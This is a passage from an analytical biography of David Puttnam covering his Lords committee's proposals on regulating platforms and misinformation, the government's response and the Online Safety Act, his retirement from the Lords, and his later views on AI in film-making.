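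The committee's central proposal dealt with harmful but legal content. Ofcom would hold platforms responsible for content they recommended, rather than for everything their users posted, once it had reached a certain level of virality or if it came from a user with a large audience. The committee put no number on either threshold. Vaccari had distinguished between free speech and "free reach", and Cobbe had said that a conspiracy video with ten viewers was not a public policy issue. A Reuters Institute study of COVID-19 misinformation gave some support for concentrating on big accounts. Prominent people had made only 20% of the false claims in its sample, but these attracted 69% of the engagement.

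Puttnam thought platforms could meet such demands. In May 2020 he told ministers that the pandemic had shown the social media companies "can do a lot more than they have necessarily made obvious" (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). He asked the ministers not to let the companies go back to doing less afterwards.

The other main proposals were:

- Ofcom could fine a platform up to 4% of its global turnover, and could make internet providers block platforms that repeatedly broke the rules.
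- Users could appeal against content decisions to an independent ombudsman, whose rulings would bind the platform and set standards for later cases. The ombudsman could not stop a platform from removing content that it had good cause to remove.
- Platforms would audit every substantial change to their recommendation algorithms for its effects on people with characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, such as race, sex, disability and sexual orientation. Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could ask for the results.
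- Ofcom would also carry out its own periodic audits, with access to the training data and to full information on what platforms were recommending. It could demand any other data relevant to the duty of care.
- Ofcom could compel platforms to help with research in the public interest. Researchers would get at least the same access to platforms' data interfaces as commercial partners, run surveys and experiments with users who consented, and analyse sensitive data in secure "clean rooms".
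- The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the Electoral Commission, Ofcom and the UK Statistics Authority would form a committee on political advertising, which the advertising code had not covered since 1999. They would work with the parties on a new code to restrict "fundamentally inaccurate" adverts during parliamentary and mayoral elections and referendums.
- Online political material would have to show who had paid for it, and platforms would keep real-time databases of political adverts. The Electoral Commission could fine campaigners £500,000 or 4% of their campaign spending, whichever was greater.

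Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, warned that complaints could overwhelm an ombudsman. The committee replied that the ombudsman could choose the cases where a ruling would have the most impact, as Facebook's new Oversight Board was meant to do.

### Auditing an algorithm

An algorithm audit tests what a system does to its users, for example whether it disadvantages a protected group. To show why audits were needed, the committee described a dispute about advertising on YouTube. Some LGBT+ video-makers were suing the company in the United States, claiming that it removed adverts from their videos disproportionately often and so cost them income. In one study, testers had tried different words on otherwise identical videos. YouTube's software withheld adverts when the words related to LGBT+ people, but allowed them when the testers replaced "gay" or "lesbian" with a random word such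 as "happy".

The committee offered an "informed guess" about the cause. The software learns from example videos labelled as suitable or unsuitable for adverts, and LGBT+ sex education videos would be among the unsuitable ones. If these make up much of the LGBT+ material in the examples, the software may learn to treat the word "gay" itself as a sign that a video is unsuitable.

An audit could catch this before the software went live. The auditor would test the software on pairs of videos that were identical except for their wording. If it refused adverts on 30 of 100 videos with LGBT+ terms but on only 5 of the 100 matching videos without them, the auditor would look for the cause in the training examples, and YouTube would have to correct those examples or justify the difference.

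Under equality law, a rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages a protected group is indirect discrimination, unless it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Keeping adverts off sexually explicit videos would probably be justified, but keeping them off a news programme because its title includes the word "lesbian" probably would not.

Google refused to discuss the case while it was in court, so the committee could not establish whether YouTube had discriminated. The committee recommended that platforms audit the algorithms that recommend content, but the software in its YouTube example decided which videos could carry adverts. Ofcom's broader power to demand data might have covered that software. Cobbe warned that companies would need legal incentives to carry out audits at all, and that even thorough testing might never remove every bias. Lord Holmes, a Conservative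 member of the committee, told Computer Weekly that he expected resistance.

### Free expression and who decides what is false

The Open Rights Group published the most detailed criticism within days, in *Winners, losers, and unanswered questions*. The group, which campaigns for digital rights and had given evidence to the inquiry, welcomed the proposals on political parties' use of personal data. But it strongly objected to putting a state regulator in charge of misinformation, because Ofcom could ask companies to remove legal political speech. It preferred to rely on the courts and on regulators independent of the state.

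The committee replied that the content would stay online, where people could still search for it or share it, but platforms would stop recommending it. The committee also wanted to keep ministers at a distance, and cited Singapore, where ministers could order the removal of false statements and first used the power against their critics. It proposed that a joint committee of MPs and peers, with no government majority, should oversee Ofcom's work in this area. These proposals address the fear of removal better than the fear of state influence, because a regulator that can penalise platforms for recommending a lawful opinion still has a lot of power over how many people hear it.

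The Open Rights Group also expected companies to suppress legitimate speech out of caution. The committee had proposed the ombudsman partly for this reason, along with a public database of typical moderation decisions and penalties for platforms that departed from their published examples. These measures would help users whose posts were removed against a platform's own rules, but would do little if the rules themselves were too cautious.

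The group also complained that the report never defined "generic harm to our democracy" or gave examples. The committee had described several such harms, including online abuse that discouraged young Muslims from taking part in political discussion. But the group was right about the definition, because the committee gave companies no way to tell when a lawful post harms democracy. The trade site ISPreview's *Lords Tell UK Gov to Stop Pandemic of Internet Misinformation* (2020) also described the plan as more censorship and blocking, though the committee would have reserved blocking for persistent offenders.

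Several witnesses had already worried about who would decide what was false. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona warned against creating a "Ministry of Truth". Guy Parker, chief executive of the ASA, said that most disputed claims in political adverts had arguments on both sides and were not outright lies. According to Margetts, the ASA, the Electoral Commission, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office all preferred that somebody else do the job. The committee proposed sharing the work among four bodies and limiting it to fundamental inaccuracy. If Parker was right, the code would not have covered most misleading adverts.

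For other content, the committee wanted to rely on accredited fact-checkers, with funding that kept them independent of government and platforms. Once a fact-checker had identified misinformation, every platform would have to label it and stop recommending it to new audiences. Facebook said its own version of this scheme cut the spread of such content by 80%. But it had only three fact-checking partners in the UK, one of which covered only Northern Ireland, and the committee admitted that fact-checking could not yet match the scale of the problem.

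Full Fact (2020), one of those partners, welcomed the report. It was not neutral, since it had given evidence to the inquiry and the proposals would have given fact-checkers a larger role. The committee also disclosed that its policy analyst had worked at Full Fact on secondment during the 2019 election.

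## The government's reply, retirement from the Lords and later views on AI, 2020–2026

On 16 July 2020, before the government had replied to the report, Baroness Barran, speaking for the government in the Lords, called it "an exemplar of rigour", according to Hansard's *Digital Platforms* (2020). The Labour peer Lord Stevenson pointed out that ministers already had the power to require online political adverts to carry imprints, which say who is behind the material, so they could have acted on that recommendation without waiting for a new law.

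The government formally replied on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Government Response to the report* (2020). Lord Lipsey, a Labour member of the committee, later found progress on imprints and the start of a coordinated approach to digital literacy, or people's ability to judge what they see online. The committee had also wanted everyone who spends money on elections, not just the parties, to declare it properly. The government answered that it must not "overburden campaigners". Another Labour member, Lord Mitchell, said a junior had probably been told to "Write 25 pages and say nothing", according to Hansard, and complained that ministers had not accepted many of the 45 recommendations.

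Puttnam called the reply "lamentable". He said it made little attempt to address the evidence and read as if a robot had written it.

In December 2020 the government published its plans for regulating platforms, which did not mention a duty of care towards democracy. Puttnam objected a few weeks later, after Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. In *The violence in Washington shows the government must bring tech giants into line*, he blamed "a decade of wilful inaction" and again called for algorithm audits and an ombudsman. He also wanted schools to teach children how platforms work, and compared the existing approach to showing a child how to ride a bicycle and forgetting the highway code.

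Puttnam told Solicitors Journal that Facebook's suspension of Trump was "sort of a relief" but raised real questions about free speech, and that his committee had attacked amplification rather than speech. As an example, he said that claims made by anyone with 5,000 or more followers should need checking, though the committee's report had set no number. He also wanted platforms' terms and conditions to follow an official code that Parliament could improve, whereas the government was planning to enforce terms that the companies wrote themselves.

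### "Power and Fear"

Puttnam made his most sweeping argument on 15 October 2021 in "Power and Fear – The Two Tyrannies", a memorial lecture for the Liberal Democrat politician Shirley Williams. He opened with condolences to the family of David Amess, the Conservative MP who had been killed that day.

Puttnam recalled his talks with Albert Speer, whose memoir he had once hoped to film. He said Speer had shown him how a few persuasive politicians can overturn a democracy by exploiting its divisions with simple messages. People needed "moral vigilance" to recognise evil early, Puttnam argued, and Speer had lacked it. When Speer drove past Berlin's burnt synagogues in November 1938, on the morning after Kristallnacht, the Nazis' organised attack on Jews, he was most offended by the broken shop windows.

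Puttnam had told the story differently in an earlier speech to the Lords, *Lord Puttnam contributes to Conduct of Debate in Public Life*. In that version, Speer was on foot a day or two later, and his main concern was that a child might cut itself on the glass. Speer is an unreliable witness, since he spent decades hiding how much he had known about Nazi crimes. But Puttnam's lesson, which does not depend on Speer's honesty, was that the unthinkable becomes thinkable, then normal, and that governments eventually enforce it.

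Puttnam saw something similar starting in Britain. He listed government bills on elections, judicial review, protest and teacher training, and said each weakened the checks on ministers. He also accused the prime minister, Boris Johnson, of trying to manoeuvre an ideological ally into the chair of Ofcom.

Puttnam compared Johnson's legislation to the law that gave Hitler absolute power in 1933 under a harmless-sounding name. He confused two measures. The title he quoted, about protecting the people and the state, belongs to the emergency decree that followed the Reichstag fire, not to the Enabling Act passed a few weeks later. The comparison is also strained, because a later Parliament could repeal any of Johnson's laws, and voters removed his party from government in 2024.

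In the lecture, Puttnam said social media companies knew exactly how to make their algorithms safer but held back because the changes would probably reduce their reach and therefore their revenue, and the founders could not face telling shareholders. He compared them with the American tobacco executives who testified to Congress in 1994, when by his account they had known for 15 years that cigarettes killed thousands of people a year. He remembered them swearing that nicotine was harmless, but they actually denied that it was addictive. He also cited carmakers. After years of studying road traffic law, he believed they had ignored safety for almost half a century.

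Puttnam had some evidence that companies knew about the harm. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had just told Congress that the company's products harmed children and weakened democracy. Facebook's own research, which she said it had ignored, found that Instagram made teenagers anxious and depressed. His claim that fixes existed also had some support. Lord Clement-Jones, who sat on the joint committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill, later told the Lords that the committee had heard evidence that making Facebook posts slightly harder to share would do as much against false content as the company's entire fact-checking scheme.

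The comparison with tobacco is weaker on the evidence of harm. By 1994 scientists had decades of evidence on what smoking does to the body. Puttnam's own committee had been more cautious about both polarisation and the profits from outrage than he was in the lecture, where he called the companies' business model "dysfunctional" and described it as capitalism "eating its young". He built on the committee's finding that platforms knew about the problem, but he ignored some of its other findings.

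He also went further than the committee on penalties. It had relied mainly on fines, with blocking for persistent offenders. "Fines have never been enough," he now said, and pointed out that the tobacco companies had paid more than $200 billion without anyone accepting personal responsibility. He had sat on company boards for fifty years, and in his experience directors paid attention when the risk register, the list of dangers facing the company, included the possibility that they could be personally responsible.

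This is a good argument, because shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the people who make the decisions could themselves be prosecuted. The government planned to hold powers over directors in reserve, and Puttnam had already doubted that this would frighten the boards of Google or Facebook. He did not say what a director would have to do, or fail to do, to break the law.

### Why he left the Lords

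Puttnam retired from the Lords on 27 October 2021, exactly 24 years after he became a peer, partly because of a limit he had proposed himself. He had told the Burns review, which looked at how to shrink the House, that members should serve for 15 years and leave at 80, or serve for 20 years and leave at 85 in exceptional cases. He was now 80 and said he certainly didn't count as exceptional. But he had already served more than 15 years when he gave that advice, so politics probably influenced the timing more.

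The government's reply to his report had disheartened him, and the Brexit debates had disheartened him further. He said he had watched ministers "twist, turn and posture", and was "staggered" by the ignorance of Irish history he heard in discussions of the border. He lives in West Cork, across the river from a mass grave of famine victims, and admitted that this might make him unusually sensitive. He thought ministers who promised an easy trade deal with the United States while ignoring the political sensitivities on the island of Ireland were either astonishingly stupid or lying. At 80, he no longer had the patience to treat "mendacious political inanity" with courtesy.

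He had already given up one post over the state of British politics. As trade envoy to Cambodia, he had helped bring senior retired judges there to explain the rule of law. He told Solicitors Journal that on his last visit the prime minister, Hun Sen, held up a British newspaper attacking judges as enemies of the people and said, "explain this to me". Puttnam wrote to Theresa May and resigned six months early.

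His final speech in the Lords, on 9 September 2021, was about standards in public life. He begged Conservatives to tell Johnson, "In God's name, go", according to Hansard's *Standards in Public Life* (2021). He also said that many of his committee's conclusions had "precisely anticipated" the attack on the Capitol. He was exaggerating, because the report had warned about collapsing trust in general. Conservatives forced Johnson out the following summer, though mainly over scandals that broke after Puttnam had left.

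Puttnam stayed in the Labour Party. He regretted that he would miss the Lords debates on the Online Safety Bill, which was to turn the government's plans for platforms into law.

### The 2022 debate and the laws that followed

The Lords did not debate the committee's report until 11 March 2022, more than twenty months after its publication. Puttnam could no longer speak in the chamber, so he watched from the steps of the throne.

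The minister, Lord Parkinson, apologised for the delay and defended the government's record. Hansard's *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report)* (2022) records him saying that the Online Safety Bill would cover misinformation and disinformation that was illegal or harmful to children, as well as some legal content harmful to adults. He said Ofcom would be able to enter companies' premises and inspect their systems, including their algorithms. The government was still considering the proposed ombudsman, he said, but feared that companies would take less responsibility for users' complaints if somebody else handled them.

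He rejected regulating the accuracy of political campaigns. He said voters should judge that for themselves, and it was not for "state quangos" to police what parties told them. The Bill would also protect "content of democratic importance", a clause meant to stop platforms from suppressing political speech. The committee had wanted a duty to stop platforms from undermining democracy.

Lord Bassam, for Labour, asked how many of the 45 recommendations the government supported. Parkinson didn't give a number.

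Baroness Fox disagreed with much of the committee's report. She argued that people in authority used the word "misinformation" to silence legitimate doubt. Her best example was the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which platforms and scientists dismissed as dangerous misinformation before many of them came to treat it as plausible. The committee had proposed making platforms stop recommending a claim once a fact-checker had rejected it. Her example is a serious problem for any such scheme, because fact-checkers can be wrong while the evidence is still coming in.

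In late 2022 the government dropped the Bill's duties on legal content harmful to adults. The Online Safety Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. Saqib Bhatti, then a minister, noted that it created a false communications offence. The offence applies to people who send information they know to be false, intending to cause real harm. It therefore covers some disinformation but no misinformation, although the committee had wanted the law to deal with both.

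| Committee's proposal | Government's position, 2020–22 | Legislation since |
|---|---|---|
| Bring misinformation and disinformation into scope | Agreed, within limits | The 2023 Act covers illegal falsehoods and content harmful to children, but mostly leaves other legal content to platforms' own terms |
| Make platforms responsible for what they recommend | Platforms should consider not amplifying harmful legal content | Platforms must reduce the risk of algorithms spreading illegal content or harming children |
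| Fines of up to 4% of global turnover | Up to £18 million or 10%, whichever is higher | As the government proposed |
| Independent ombudsman | Under consideration, with doubts | The 2023 Act created none |
| Algorithm audits | Ofcom could inspect algorithms | Ofcom has powers to inspect, but platforms have no general duty to audit for discrimination |
| Access to data for researchers | Ofcom would report on access and could issue guidance | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for an access scheme |
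| Imprints on online political material | Agreed | The Elections Act 2022 requires them |
| Election fines of £500,000 or 4% of campaign spending | No increase in the Elections Bill | The 2022 Act left the maximum at £20,000; the government proposed £500,000 in July 2025 |

The law is therefore tougher on fines than the committee proposed, but much narrower on content. For legal falsehoods aimed at adults, the government chose the approach Puttnam had opposed. In an October 2021 paper published by UK Parliament, the government explained that the biggest platforms would have to say what they allowed and enforce their own rules consistently. A platform can comply by writing permissive rules. The Act also does little to make platforms change how they recommend these falsehoods.

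Puttnam had wanted directors to be held personally responsible for online harm. Under the Online Safety Act, senior managers can be prosecuted, but only in limited cases, such as failing to give Ofcom information it has demanded.

Parts of the Act were slow to take effect. In *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, the science secretary, Kendall (2025), told Ofcom that the duties on illegal content and child safety were in place and pressed it to implement the rest as quickly as possible. According to the campaign group Free Speech Union (2026), Ofcom had still not decided in February 2026 which platforms belonged to "category 1", the group with the extra duties.

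Researchers also had to wait for access to platforms' data. The 2025 Act allowed ministers to provide it but did not itself do so. Beyond the Vote (2025) summarises a government letter of September 2025 in which ministers said they were still considering an Ofcom report on the obstacles researchers faced.

The ombudsman came up again in July 2025, when the Lords discussed "super-complaints", which let approved organisations report widespread problems to Ofcom. One peer recalled long arguments over why the previous government had thought an ombudsman unnecessary, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*. Super-complaints may expose a pattern of bad decisions, but they don't let an individual user appeal against the removal of a post.

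Ofcom's work on education came closer to what the committee had wanted. According to DSIT, the government's science and technology department, the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to raise awareness of misinformation and disinformation and to publish a media literacy strategy every three years.

It is hard to say how much of this came from Puttnam's committee. Lipsey told the Lords that the joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill "flowed directly from our work". Stevenson, who sat on the joint committee, said that the report had influenced much of that committee's thinking. His account is stronger evidence than Lipsey's because he had not served on Puttnam's committee, though he was also a Labour colleague. Parkinson said that the Elections Bill included measures Puttnam's committee had recommended, such as imprints, but he did not say that the committee was the reason. The government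 already had the power to require imprints, so the report may only have added pressure.

### Artificial intelligence and film

By 2025 Puttnam was talking about AI mostly as a film-maker and teacher. At that year's Rome Film Festival he welcomed falling costs, saying film-makers could now afford to put their ideas on screen, according to Screen Daily's *David Puttnam reflects on AI, YouTube and why 'Local Hero' is his favourite film*.

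*An uncertain future* reports an example Puttnam gave McCarthy in 2026, after a panel on AI at the Fastnet Film Festival in West Cork. A friend needed an aerial battle for a Second World War project, and every estimate was well over £100,000. Puttnam said an AI company then did the whole sequence "beautifully" for £15,000. He added that renting the equipment for this kind of work could be very expensive.

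Puttnam also uses AI himself. He chairs Atticus Education, an online company that gives audio-visual seminars to students around the world, and has about 5,000 film clips to draw on. He used to find the right one from memory, and says digital archiving and recall have been a huge help.

Even so, he doubts that AI will transform film-making. He expects it to change things, but thinks people have spent an enormous amount of money and effort making it seem capable of things it probably can't do. His own example suggests the change could be large for film-makers with little money, who might otherwise have to cut the battle from the script.

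The Irish director Megan K Fox, whom McCarthy also interviewed, was more worried about jobs. She said people learn their craft in junior posts in animation and post-production, and that it would be short-sighted to give this work to AI. Her objection applies to the £15,000 battle, because some of the money saved would have paid the people who normally do such work.

Puttnam was most critical of using algorithms to decide which films to make. He argued that audiences want films to surprise them and will get bored if studios and investors keep choosing what resembles last week's success. He had made much the same complaint about Hollywood in the 1980s, when executives copied one another's hits. An algorithm trained on past box-office results could make this copying worse, but a studio could also use one to find audiences its executives had overlooked.

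He said that nearly all the questions at the festival came back to the ethical use of AI, and he supported "ethical and responsible regulation". Asked what he wanted, he answered, "The key is evidence." AI companies collect information to make their systems more accurate, and he thought people should similarly collect evidence to improve how they respond. The principle is sensible, but it does not settle which uses of AI the law should restrict or how much evidence a regulator would need before acting. He spoke to McCarthy about film, media coverage of AI and regulation, but not about the wider dangers of more capable AI systems.

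In November 2026 Puttnam stepped back from one of his remaining posts in the film industry, the presidency of the National Film and Television School. The school named Barbara Broccoli, the former producer of the James Bond films, as his successor (Priestley, 2026, *Barbara Broccoli named NFTS President*). Puttnam became President Emeritus, an honorary role.
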